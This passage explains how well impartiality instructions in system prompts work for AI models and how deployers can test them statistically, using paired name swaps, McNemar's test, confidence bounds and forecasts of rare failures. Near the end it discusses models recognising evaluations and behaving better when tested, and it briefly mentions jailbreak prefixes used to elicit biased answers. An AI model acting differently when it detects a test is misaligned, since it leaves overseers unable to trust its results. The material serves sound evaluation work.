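The first term reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty, and the second reflects changes between versions of the same question. Suppose a model answers four questions, getting two right in every version, one right in half the versions and one wrong in every version. The second term is 0.25/4 = 0.0625 and the total variance is 0.234, so changes between versions account for 27% of the variance. They accounted for about half in most of the open-weight models that Romanou and colleagues tested. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 had lower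 total variance, but changes between versions still accounted for more than 25% of it. The measured shares are upper limits, because the researchers ran each version only once and some of the changes may be random.

Paraphrasing did little harm to most of these models. On six multiple-choice tests, the most damaging paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 0.4 points on average, while the most damaging typing or spacing change lowered it by 6.5. For GPT-5, which the researchers ran with minimal reasoning, the drops were 5.7 and 9.3 points. A deployer can proofread the system prompt but can't control how users spell their queries.

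Following an instruction may be more fragile than answering a question. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes a 2025 test by Dong and colleagues that gives a model credit only if it succeeds on every close variant of a request, including some with distracting additions. Scores were up to 61.8% lower than in ordinary testing. GPT-5, the steadiest model, scored 18.3% lower.

The best wording of a prompt may differ from query to query, in which case choosing one wording does not solve the problem. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis, Sadrieh (2026) tested four models from two families and found that one template was rarely the best or the worst for every example. The particular combination of phrasing and example accounted for 54% of the variability on single examples, and for over 70% in some tasks. If the same is true of impartiality instructions, a deployer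 who rewrites one to fix a failure may cause a failure on another query.

Some judgements hardly depend on wording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked models which of two things to attend to first, such as a watercolour or a dog in a waterproof coat when it starts to rain. It found no statistically reliable shift in four models' choices across 262 paraphrased prompts. This could be because the models had strong preferences, in which case wording would have more effect on close decisions, such as those about borderline job applications.

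### Three hundred versions of one questionnaire

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of testing to political answers. It used the Political Compass Test on eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, all open-weight models from 2025 with up to 32 billion parameters. Respondents rate 62 statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and their answers produce an economic score (left to right) and a social score (libertarian to authoritarian), each from −10 to 10.

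Testing every combination of settings would have been too expensive, so the researchers sampled 300 configurations for each model and political role. The configurations varied in eight ways: the language, any introductory text, the wording of the instruction, whether the question or the options came first, the labels of the options, their order, and the length and wording of any political persona. The sample was chosen so that each setting appeared about equally often.

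Language was among the strongest influences and often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The wording of the instruction and the labels of the options also mattered, but personas had much larger effects. Gemma 3 12B had an economic score of −2.73 without a persona, 6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire economics and −7.42 as a Marxist. Wording therefore matters little when a prompt asks for an extreme position, but it matters more when the aim is neutrality, because an error of half a point is large compared with the 2.73 points the instruction has to correct.

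One persona was a centrist, which comes close to an instruction to be neutral. It made Gemma 3 27B's answers much milder. On economic statements, the share at the strong ends of the scale fell from 61% to 21%. But the share that leaned left fell only from 71% to 64%, and on social statements the share that leaned libertarian went from 70% to 71%. The model mostly took the same side, but less strongly. An auditor who recorded only average scores could mistake this for a change of position.

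A score near zero can also come from answers that have nothing to do with the questions. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, appeared centrist under every persona, but its answers pointed in each direction about half the time, as random answers would. Format can also make a model appear to have a political leaning when it doesn't. A model that always chose the first option in the standard order would get a social score of 4.36, on the authoritarian side. Debevc and colleagues varied the order and labels of the options so that such habits would cancel out.

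Explicit reasoning made the Qwen models' scores steadier. In a version of the test where the models wrote an answer before choosing an option, turning on reasoning mode reduced the spread of social scores across configurations by 44% at the median, and that of economic scores by 15%. Economic scores also moved 0.33 points to the left on average, so the smaller spread does not just reflect a more precise measurement of the same position. The two modes used different sampling settings, which may explain part of the difference.

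The user's choice of words can matter as much as the deployer's. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models matched questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. Because the terms carry political associations, this is not prompt sensitivity in the strict sense, but it is still a problem for a deployer who wants people on both sides to get the same answer.

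### Longer conversations

A system prompt normally appears once, and the conversation grows after it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tested whether the prompt's influence lasts. They gave each of two copies of a chatbot its own system prompt and had the copies talk to each other for eight rounds. At each round they replaced the latest message with a test question and measured whether the reply still followed the system prompt. LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5, both old models, drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. LLaMA2 also gradually adopted the other copy's instruction, which could have influenced it only through that copy's messages.

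Li and colleagues hypothesize that the drift occurs because the system prompt receives less attention as the conversation grows. If the model spread its attention evenly, a prompt of 100 tokens would receive 10% of it after 1,000 tokens and 2% after 5,000. In the smaller LLaMA2-7B, they found instead that the prompt's share stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next.

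Loss of attention is probably not the whole explanation. *DIAL* (2026) describes a method that steers the model at every token instead of relying on text at the start of the conversation. Its effect still weakened over ten turns, perhaps because the method was trained only on single responses. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites another explanation, by Lu and colleagues, in which a model's activations gradually move away from those typical of its trained assistant character.

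Newer models still follow instructions less accurately as a conversation gets longer, though the best ones decline more slowly. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in conversations of 50 turns. A simulated user set requirements such as "Don't use any pronouns" and then asked about everyday matters. The table shows how much accuracy fell between the first turn and the last.

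| Requirements | Average of all models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model |
|---|---|---|
| One, given at the start | 26% | up to 12% |
| Three, given at the start | 38% | 25% |
| Three, added one at a time | 63% | 40% |

When the user replaced a requirement with a new one, accuracy returned to about its initial level and then usually fell faster than before. These requirements came from the user, so a system prompt might hold up better in models strongly trained to rank instructions by priority.

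The difference between open-weight and closed models was clearer in *IHBench* (2026), which tested how well voice agents carry out a task after an interruption. On average, the log-odds of success fell by 0.053 per user turn in open-weight models and by 0.016 in closed ones. Over 20 turns, those declines would reduce a success rate of 80% to 58% in open-weight models and 74% in closed ones. GPT Realtime 2 and GPT Realtime 1.5 showed no decline.

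Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, dispute that drift keeps growing. They had small and medium-sized open-weight models play users with a goal, and at each turn measured the divergence D between the model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1. They then fitted the change from one turn to the next as

change in D = a + bD

When b is negative, divergence tends to move toward D = −a/b, falling if it is above that level and rising if it is below. For Llama 3.1 8B the level was 20.4. Reminding the model of its goal at the fourth and seventh turns lowered it to 17.6.

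The two studies are compatible. Dongre and colleagues used much shorter conversations than Canaverde and colleagues, and measured distance from another model, not whether the output met a requirement. A model's drift may also level off at a point where the model often ignores the instruction.

Both studies suggest that restating an instruction helps, but strengthening an impartiality instruction can make it overcorrect. In the schematic log-odds model, suppose that a name adds a bias of 0.5 and the instruction subtracts 1.0 at the start of a conversation, leaving a bias of −0.5. If the instruction's effect fades to 0.5, the bias disappears, but a reminder at that point would bring back the overcorrection. If the effect fades to zero, the original bias returns. The same applicant could be at a disadvantage, treated fairly or favoured, depending on when the recruiter asked.

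### Many instructions at once

Deployers usually write an impartiality instruction alongside rules about tone, length, format and forbidden subjects. IFScale (2025), by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, tests how well models follow many instructions at once. Kutomanov summarises it along with its successors. In the test, the model must write a business report that includes between 10 and 500 specified words. When there were 500, the best of 20 models included 68% of them. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then declined quickly, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily. With 150 to 200 words on the list, models were more likely to omit those near the end.

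Few system prompts contain 500 instructions, but perfect compliance becomes rare with far fewer. If a model follows each rule 95% of the time, and failures are independent, it follows all of 10 rules in 60% of its answers and all of 80 rules in less than 2%. Eliav's tests, also in Kutomanov's summary, gave a similar result. With 80 rules, almost every answer from each of five models broke at least one, whatever the format of the rules and whether they were in the system prompt or the user's message. In another test, which used longer and more varied instructions from real agent applications, even the best model fully complied less than 30% of the time.

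These figures depend on reliable scoring. A lenient grader can make an overloaded prompt look far more dependable than it is, which is the opposite of the error that Hua and colleagues describe. When Harada and colleagues gave models ten instructions at once, a program scored 21.3% of the answers as meeting all of them, while a model acting as judge scored 65.7% as doing so.

Kutomanov's own experiment used the simplest possible rule, replacing one word with another in a meaningless text. Across 642,430 replacements, GPT-4o mini could handle 37 or 38 such rules while getting 95% of the replacements right. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could handle only 18 or 19. Newer models can probably handle more, but these limits don't apply to impartiality instructions, which are far more complex.

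The kind of instruction matters as well as the number. Mittal combined requirements about the form of an answer with increasingly difficult tasks. Compliance fell by 2% to 21% overall and by up to 50% for requirements that applied to the end of the answer, but hardly at all for prohibitions. The result for prohibitions gives little reason to expect models to follow "do not discriminate", because avoiding a forbidden word is much easier than undoing the influence of a name. Restating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90% to 100%.

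A single rule, such as the 30-word limit in the Washington Post's test, can leave no room for opposing arguments, so a deployer can't tell whether a prompt has space for them just by counting its rules.

### Randomness and temperature

A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the choice of each token is. If z_i is the model's score for token i, the software picks it with probability

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_k exp(z_k/T)

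Lowering the temperature (T) makes the most probable token even more likely. At T = 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score. Many deployers choose this setting for decisions because the same application should always get the same answer.

That consistency can be misleading. Suppose that one wording of an instruction gives a candidate log-odds of 0.4 and an equivalent wording gives −0.4.

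| Temperature | Chance of yes, first wording | Chance of yes, second wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

At a temperature of 1, repeated runs would show that this is a borderline case. At a temperature of 0, each wording gives the same answer every time, but changing the wording reverses the decision. In the four largest models that Debevc and colleagues tested, lowering the temperature made the answers to a fixed prompt less random but made the models more sensitive to changes in the prompt, while the total variation stayed about the same. This trade-off was strongest in the Qwen models.

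Even at temperature zero, identical inputs don't always produce identical outputs. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. On a shared server, the order can depend on how many other requests the machine is processing. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. Outputs are most likely to differ in borderline cases and long answers.

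### When the model changes

When a company rents a model through an online interface, the system may change without the company noticing, even if the company keeps its prompt the same. Mizrahi and colleagues left closed models out of their main experiment partly because providers reportedly added hidden text to users' prompts or sent requests to other models. xAI blamed the Grok incident of July 2025 on a change to the prompt, not to the model.

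An improved model isn't necessarily better at following an old prompt. "Excludes" and "lacks" had opposite effects on two sizes of Flan-T5, so a wording that suits one model may not suit another in the same family. Romanou and colleagues found that a single change of format or spelling altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. A deployer who chose an instruction because it worked best in last year's model has only weak evidence that it will work best in this year's. Some providers offer dated versions, such as the August 7, 2025 version of GPT-5 that Romanou and colleagues used. Using one should keep the model itself the same until the provider withdraws it.

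### Dividing up the variation

Suppose a deployer scores political answers for balance on a scale from 0 to 100. They test many queries with several wordings of the same neutrality instruction on several models, and repeat each combination. The variation between repeated runs gives the share of the total variation due to sampling, and comparing average scores across queries, wordings and models gives the other shares. The numbers in this table are invented.

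| Source of variation | Variance | Share | Remains with one wording and one model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query: some questions get less balanced answers whatever the wording | 45 | 45% | Yes |
| Wording: some versions work better on every query | 5 | 5% | No |
| Query and wording combined: the best version differs between queries | 20 | 20% | Yes |
| Model | 15 | 15% | No |
| Sampling | 15 | 15% | Yes |
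| **Total** | **100** | **100%** | **80 remains** |

Using a single wording and a single model removes only a fifth of the variance here. Setting the temperature to zero would also remove most of the variance from sampling, but the results of Debevc and colleagues suggest that some of it would reappear as sensitivity to wording.

The table also shows that testing many queries is more informative than repeating one. If the deployer runs one random query 100 times, the sampling variance of the average falls to 0.15, but the 65 points of variance that depend on the query remain. The average would typically miss the true average for that prompt and model by about 8 points (√65.15). If the deployer runs 100 different queries once each, the variance of the average is 80/100, and the typical error is about 0.9 points.

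## How to verify that a prompt works across many queries

A company can test an impartiality instruction without access to the model's internals by running the model on a large sample of realistic queries, with and without the instruction, and counting the failures under each prompt. For the screening assistant, a thorough test on 500 applications takes about 4,000 requests.

### Turning the instruction into a rule

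The company first has to replace "do not discriminate" with a measurable property, such as the yes-or-no decision staying the same when the applicant's name or pronouns change. It should also decide what failure rate it will accept before it sees any results. Otherwise it can pick whichever measure looks best afterwards, and in several of the hiring and triage studies the parity gap shrank while the flip rate stayed the same or rose.

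An assistant that rejects every applicant would pass, so the test must also measure competence. The company could have recruiters label 200 of the applications and check that the instruction doesn't reduce the model's agreement with their labels.

### Choosing queries and building pairs

The best source of test queries is a random sample of real ones, such as 500 applications from the past year. The test should use the whole prompt the company will deploy, including the job description and any text about the employer, because such text brought back racial gaps that simpler hiring prompts had hidden. If the assistant will answer recruiters' questions over long conversations, some tests should be long conversations too. A company with no past queries can collect some in a small trial. Invented queries are a weaker substitute, since their author may leave out whatever makes real ones difficult.

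Each application then needs a second version that differs only in the irrelevant fact. A simple program that swaps names and pronouns is safer than a language model that rewrites the text. Someone should still compare the two versions word by word, since Christian and Mazor found unintended differences in most of the prompt sets they checked. The model should receive each version in a fresh conversation.

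Demographic information is relevant to some queries. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes about 2,500 pairs drawn from four public collections. Each pair is labeled for whether the demographic information changes what a correct response requires, under a policy that the researchers developed with domain experts. A deployer can label its own pairs in the same way and divide them into a set where the output should stay the same and a set where it should change. An instruction that makes the model ignore a relevant fact will fail on the second set.

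### Separating bias from instability

If the model's decision changes with the name, the name may not be the reason. The company can find out how much of the change has other causes by running four versions of every application, each with the instruction and without it:

| Version | Change from the original | What a different decision may reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – |
| Repeat | None | Chance |
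| Paraphrase | A few words unrelated to identity | Chance or sensitivity to wording |
| Swap | Name and pronouns | Chance, sensitivity to wording or the identity itself |

Comparing against a paraphrase can change the conclusion. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they reworded one sentence and kept the gender the same, it changed its answer on 14.1%. The difference is well within chance.

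Repeating the identical prompt would have been an inadequate control. In a further experiment on medical triage, the researchers tested two Llama models with four kinds of edit and three yes-or-no questions. In 14 of the 24 combinations, the edit changed the output more than repeated sampling did, but in 12 of those 14 its effect was not significantly larger than that of a paraphrase. The paraphrase also has to change about as much text as the edit being tested. On one triage question, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of decisions, while those that changed 60% flipped 14%.

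Yang and colleagues also repeated Tamkin and colleagues' 2023 discrimination test on the two Llama models. The differences between groups reached 1.00 in log-odds, but none of the 14 differences was significantly larger than the effect of a paraphrase of similar length. This doesn't overturn the original result, which was for Claude 2.0, or prove that the Llama models are unbiased. A paraphrase can slightly change the meaning of a prompt, which increases the paraphrase's effect and makes a real bias harder to detect.

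Whether the model was biased or merely unstable makes little difference to a rejected applicant, but it matters for the remedy. An instruction about discrimination is unlikely to fix a model whose decisions change whenever the text changes. The company may do better to average several runs or use another model.

The direction of the changes matters too, since only a bias should push decisions consistently one way. When Yang and colleagues changed biographies from male to female, the log-odds that Qwen3 32B chose "professor" over "nurse" fell by about 0.5. But the flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher than for paraphrases, because the log-odds were usually too far from zero for a shift of 0.5 to change the answer. A deployer with access to the model's probabilities can find a small, consistent bias that a count of flips would miss.

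### Counting what the instruction fixed and what it broke

Suppose the decision flips with the name in 60 of the 500 pairs without the instruction, and in 30 with it. The flip rate has halved, from 12% to 6%. Comparing the same pairs under both prompts gives more detail:

| | Flips with instruction | Same decision with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| **Flips without instruction** | 15 | 45 |
| **Same decision without instruction** | 15 | 425 |

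The instruction fixed 45 pairs and created failures in 15 others. McNemar's test checks whether such an imbalance could be chance. It ignores the 440 pairs whose status stayed the same and asks whether the other 60 were equally likely to change in either direction. With b pairs fixed and c newly failing, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (45 − 15)² / 60 = 15

If the instruction had no overall effect, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, and a value of 15 or more about once in 10,000 tests. The company can be confident that the instruction reduces flips on queries like these.

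The test does not measure whether the 15 new failures are acceptable. An instruction that fixed 30 pairs and broke 30 would have a statistic of 0, although it changed the result for 60 applicants. Here, the instruction appears to have caused half of the remaining failures, and the applicants in those pairs gain nothing from the 45 pairs it fixed.

Some of the 15 new failures may be due to chance. If two runs of an identical application disagree 3% of the time, the 440 pairs that were stable without the instruction would produce about 13 flips in a second round even if the instruction had no effect. To check, the company can run both versions of each new failure another 20 times under each prompt. If an applicant gets a yes in 18 of 20 runs under one name and 4 of 20 under the other with the instruction, but the two names do equally well without it, the failure is real. If both names get a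 yes about half the time under both prompts, the applicant is borderline and the flip was due to chance.

The company should also check which group each new failure favours. If 12 of the 15 favour the previously disadvantaged group, the instruction has probably overcorrected in those cases, since a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only 3.5% of the time. The fixed push in the schematic log-odds model would produce this pattern. Reading the 15 applications may reveal something they share, such as the type of job. The company might then hide the names for those jobs, or for all jobs, instead of relying on the sentence in the prompt.

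### Error bars and sample size

A flip rate of 6% in 500 pairs is an estimate, and another 500 pairs would give a slightly different figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. For a pass-or-fail score with average p over n independent questions, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is

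SE = √[p(1 − p)/n]

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. Here the standard error is 1.1 percentage points, so the flip rate with the instruction is 6% ± 2.1.

To measure the effect of the instruction, Miller recommends taking the difference between the two prompts on each question and computing the standard error of those differences. Questions that are hard under one prompt tend to be hard under the other, and subtracting removes this shared variation. In the example, the 6-point reduction has a standard error of 1.5 points if the company compares results pair by pair, but 1.8 if it treats the two flip rates as coming from separate samples. The paired interval runs from 3 to 9 points.

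The same approach tells a company how many pairs it needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of δ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent pairs is

n = 7.85 × v / δ²

where v is the variance of the paired differences. If the instruction changes the status of 12% of pairs, as in the example, v is 0.12 − δ². Detecting a drop of 6 points takes about 250 pairs, and detecting a drop of 3 points takes about 1,040. A test with 100 pairs would usually miss either one, and a company could wrongly conclude that the instruction does nothing.

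Running each pair several times also helps, but only up to a point. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from zero to one across questions, running every question twice reduces the variance of the average by a third, and running it four times reduces it by half. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are in the sample. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to make results steadier. In the same example, a temperature of zero triples the variance between questions. The company should test at the temperature it will use.

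These formulas assume that the pairs are independent, and test sets often break that assumption. Anthropic's 1,350 pairs for measuring even-handedness, for example, come from only 150 topics, with nine pairs on each. If a model is uneven on abortion in an essay, it may well be uneven on abortion in a story too. With m pairs in each group and a correlation ρ between results in the same group, the effective number of pairs is

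n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If results within a topic had a correlation of 0.2, a value chosen for illustration, the effective sample size would be 1,350 / (1 + 8 × 0.2) = 1,350 / 2.6, or about 519 pairs. A score of 94% would then have a margin of ± 2.0 points instead of ± 1.3. If results within a topic were always identical, the 1,350 pairs would give only as much information as 150 independent pairs.

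Real correlations can be stronger than this. Miller examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages and found that the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. The test was only about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions.

The screening test has the same weakness if its 500 pairs come from 50 résumés with ten pairs of names each. If results from the same résumé have a correlation of 0.2, dividing the McNemar statistic by 1 + 9 × 0.2 reduces it from 15 to about 5.4. The improvement would still be significant, but with much weaker evidence. A company with a fixed budget learns more from testing 500 different résumés than from testing 50 résumés ten times each with different names.

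### Checking the grader against people

A program can check whether two yes-or-no decisions match. Political answers and written assessments need a grader, and the grader's errors affect the result. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) reported a pooled bias rate of 26% in paired questions, but the graders differed significantly in how much bias they found.

A deployer can measure these errors by having at least two people judge a few hundred outputs without seeing the grader's scores or knowing which prompt produced each output. Suppose the people's agreed labels show that a model grader catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 3% of good responses. If the true failure rate is 2%, the grader will report

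0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 4.7%

and more than 60% of the failures it reports will be false alarms. The deployer can recover the true rate from

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

which gives (0.047 − 0.03) / 0.87, or about 2%. The correction works only if the grader makes the same kinds of error under both prompts. An instruction that makes answers more evasive could break that condition, since some graders accept an evasive answer as balanced and others don't. The human check should therefore include outputs from both.

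### Comparing wordings without fooling oneself

Many companies will try several versions of an instruction and keep the one that scores best. That version's score will be too good, because it was chosen partly by luck. Suppose ten wordings all have a true flip rate of 6%, and the company tests each on a separate sample of 500 pairs. The lowest of the ten results will average about 4.4%. The company can avoid this error by setting some queries aside at the start, choosing the wording on the rest, and running the final test once on the queries it set aside. If it then changes the prompt in response to the result, it needs new queries to test the prompt again.

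Testing every wording on every query is expensive, and Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, offer a cheaper method called PromptEval. It runs a small, balanced selection of the combinations and fits a model to the results. In its basic form, the probability that wording i succeeds on query j is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(θ_i − β_j)])

where θ_i is the quality of the wording and β_j is the difficulty of the query. If a wording has θ = 2, its chance of success is 0.88 on a query with β = 0 and 0.50 on a query with β = 2. The fitted model fills in the combinations that nobody ran, and the deployer can then estimate how good a typical wording is and how bad the worst 5% are. On the academic exam MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated the spread across 100 templates for about the cost of testing two.

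For the screening assistant, testing 100 wordings on 500 pairs each would take 50,000 runs. Two ordinary tests use 1,000 runs, enough to try each wording on ten pairs. At a flip rate of 6%, most wordings would fail on one pair or none, so the estimates would depend heavily on the formula, probably more than estimates for exam questions that models often get wrong.

The formula also treats each wording as having the same effect on every query, apart from differences in difficulty. Sadrieh's results conflict with that for single examples, where the best wording usually depended on the query. The method is therefore better suited to estimating the average performance of many wordings than to predicting which applicants one wording will fail. It also covers only the wordings the deployer includes.

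### What a clean result guarantees

Suppose the final test has 300 independent pairs and finds no failures at all. The standard error formula then gives zero, which would mean perfect certainty, so the company needs a different calculation. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, just under 5%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A convenient approximation for any clean test is

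upper limit ≈ 3/n

A 1% failure rate would still mean 10,000 failures in a million queries. To lower the upper limit on the failure rate to one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 pairs without a failure. If the 300 pairs came from only 30 résumés, and all ten versions of each résumé passed or failed together, the limit would be 9.5% instead of 1%.

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, build a formal certificate on this kind of reasoning. The tester first specifies a distribution Δ of prompt sets, in which the prompts of each set differ only in the demographic group they mention, and a detector D that returns 0 when the responses show no bias. The certificate is an interval for

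P[D(responses to a random prompt set from Δ) = 0]

The method draws independent prompt sets, counts how many get unbiased responses, and uses the Clopper–Pearson formula to compute an exact confidence interval for the unbiased share. The formula works even when there are no failures. If 300 sets all get unbiased responses, the two-sided 95% interval runs from 98.8% to 100%. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it also works for closed models.

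To test models under hostile conditions, the researchers put random tokens or altered jailbreaks (text meant to get past a model's safety training) in front of a fixed set of prompts. Prefixes based on jailbreaks easily brought out biased responses, even from leading models of the time, and larger models were not consistently fairer.

A company could instead define Δ as a random draw from its own applications. *Lumos* (2025), a later certification framework, also covers counterfactual bias, so a tester could build on it. Either way, the guarantee holds only if the samples are independent and the detector is right. It also applies only to the average over Δ. Even with a certificate that 99% of prompt sets get unbiased responses, the model could fail every time on the remaining 1%, and those might all concern the same group of applicants.

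### Forecasting rare failures and searching for them

When failures are too rare to appear in a test, a deployer can still look at how close each query came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The queries with the highest probabilities account for much of the risk, and the highest probability in a sample rises fairly regularly as the sample grows. They fit a straight line between ln n and −ln(−ln p) for the ten worst test queries, where p is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, and then extend the line to larger values of n.

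For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. On the straight line, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same factor, which here is two thirds:

| Rarity of the query | −ln p | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | 4.6% |
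| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | 12.9% |

In a test of 1,000 queries, no query would have failed more than about 1 time in 100, but among 100,000 queries, one is forecast to fail about 1 time in 8.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. They also wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various jobs and personalities, and forecast how likely the model would be, under the worst of them, to choose a power-seeking or similar answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 in the most important cases, where no system prompt in the test set had made the unwanted answer the more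 likely one. A platform whose customers write their own system prompts faces a similar problem.

None of these experiments was about bias. Flips don't suit the method well, because decisions about borderline candidates often flip by chance, and those candidates would fill the top of the list and hide the biased cases. A better target would be a behaviour that should almost never occur, such as an assessment that cites the applicant's religion as a weakness.

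A company can also search for failures on purpose. Earlier results suggest testing occupations on which the model was strongly biased before the instruction, hints at caste, emotionally charged political questions, other languages, and late turns in a long conversation. A second model can repeatedly rewrite a query and keep the versions that widen the difference in how the model treats two names. Jones and colleagues note that such searches may find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and may miss others because they test the wrong kinds of queries. The company should list the failures it finds as known faults but leave these tests out of the failure rate, because the queries are not a random sample.

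### When use differs from the test

Every method described so far relies on some match between the test and later use:

| Method | Main assumption | How it fails if the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Error bars (Miller) | Test queries are a random sample of the queries that matter | A narrow interval surrounds the wrong average |
| PromptEval (Maia Polo and colleagues) | The wordings are in the chosen pool, and quality and difficulty combine as in the formula | Estimates don't cover new wordings or unusual combinations of wording and query |
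| Certificate (Chaudhary and colleagues) | Prompt sets are independent draws from a stated distribution | The bound doesn't apply to prompts from another distribution |
| Forecast (Jones and colleagues) | Test and later queries have the same distribution, and the trend continues | New kinds of query are riskier than the trend predicts |

Even a small mismatch between the test queries and later queries can greatly raise the possible failure rate. Suppose the 300 clean pairs all concerned IT jobs, and the company then starts to use the assistant for nursing jobs, which make up 10% of later applications. The 1% limit still applies to the IT jobs, but the test gives no limit for nursing jobs, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%.

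A prompt's failure rate can also change when the mix of familiar queries changes. If a chatbot answers unevenly on 0.5% of calm political questions and 20% of charged ones, its overall failure rate is about 1.5% when 5% of the questions are charged and 8.3% when 40% are, as might happen before an election. Reporting a separate rate for each kind of query lets the deployer recalculate the overall rate when the mix changes. This doesn't help when people adapt to the system, such as applicants who learn which phrases get a better response from the assistant.

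The company should therefore repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt or the kind of job changes. It can rerun the old pairs and compare the old and new versions with McNemar's test, then add fresh queries in case the old ones no longer resemble current use. A provider can change a rented model without notice, so a small regular check is also worthwhile. If the flip rate was 6%, the company could test 100 new pairs a week and investigate whenever 12 or more flip. That rule would cause about one false alarm a year, and if the rate rose to 15%, it would have an 84% chance of detecting the rise in the first week.

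### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead if the model detects it and behaves differently as a result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It advises reading the alignment results together with the findings on evaluation awareness, which are signs that the model can tell it is being tested. The card also has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model discusses in its written reasoning how someone will grade or reward its answer. OpenAI added the warning six days after first publishing the card, when it also clarified which tests it had built after training the model. The timing of a test matters because a model may have learned the expected answers to an older one.

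A simple calculation shows how much this could distort a result. If a model recognises a share r of the test queries and never fails on those, a true failure rate f will appear as

observed rate = (1 − r) × f

With r = 80%, a true failure rate of 5% appears as 1% in the test. The clean test of 300 pairs would then put an upper bound of about 5%, instead of 1%, on the failure rate in real use. Nobody knows r for a particular test, and it can't be reliably estimated from the model's written reasoning, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

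Tests of impartiality may be fairly easy for a model to recognise. Many use the same stock names and short, artificial cases, and a long statement about discrimination just before a résumé could also suggest an audit. Even without any intention to deceive, a model might then answer more impartially in tests than in ordinary use, because its training may have linked such texts with careful, even-handed answers.

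The best way to keep the assistant from recognizing a test is to make the test indistinguishable from real use. A company can take real applications as they arrive, send a copy of each with a different name through the same system, and compare the two decisions without acting on the one for the copy. It can also compare the assistant's acceptance rates in the test and on similar real applications. A clear difference would suggest that the test doesn't represent real use, even if the assistant didn't recognize it as a test.

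### What US rules accept as proof

A company that sells a model to the US government may have to show its evidence to someone else. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for language models that agencies buy. Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into the outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

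*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the White House's budget office (OMB), explains how agencies should apply the order. At a minimum, an agency must ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; resources for users, such as tutorials; and a way to report outputs that break the principles. None of these has to include a test for bias, although model cards often contain some scores.

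An agency may ask for more if it thinks the use requires it. OMB lists system prompts and the methods and results of bias tests, such as tests using pairs of prompts on political topics. It also suggests asking resellers about any system prompts they have added. The guidance sets no minimum number of pairs, margin of error or passing score, so a vendor could meet the request with ten favourable pairs. However, the agency can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

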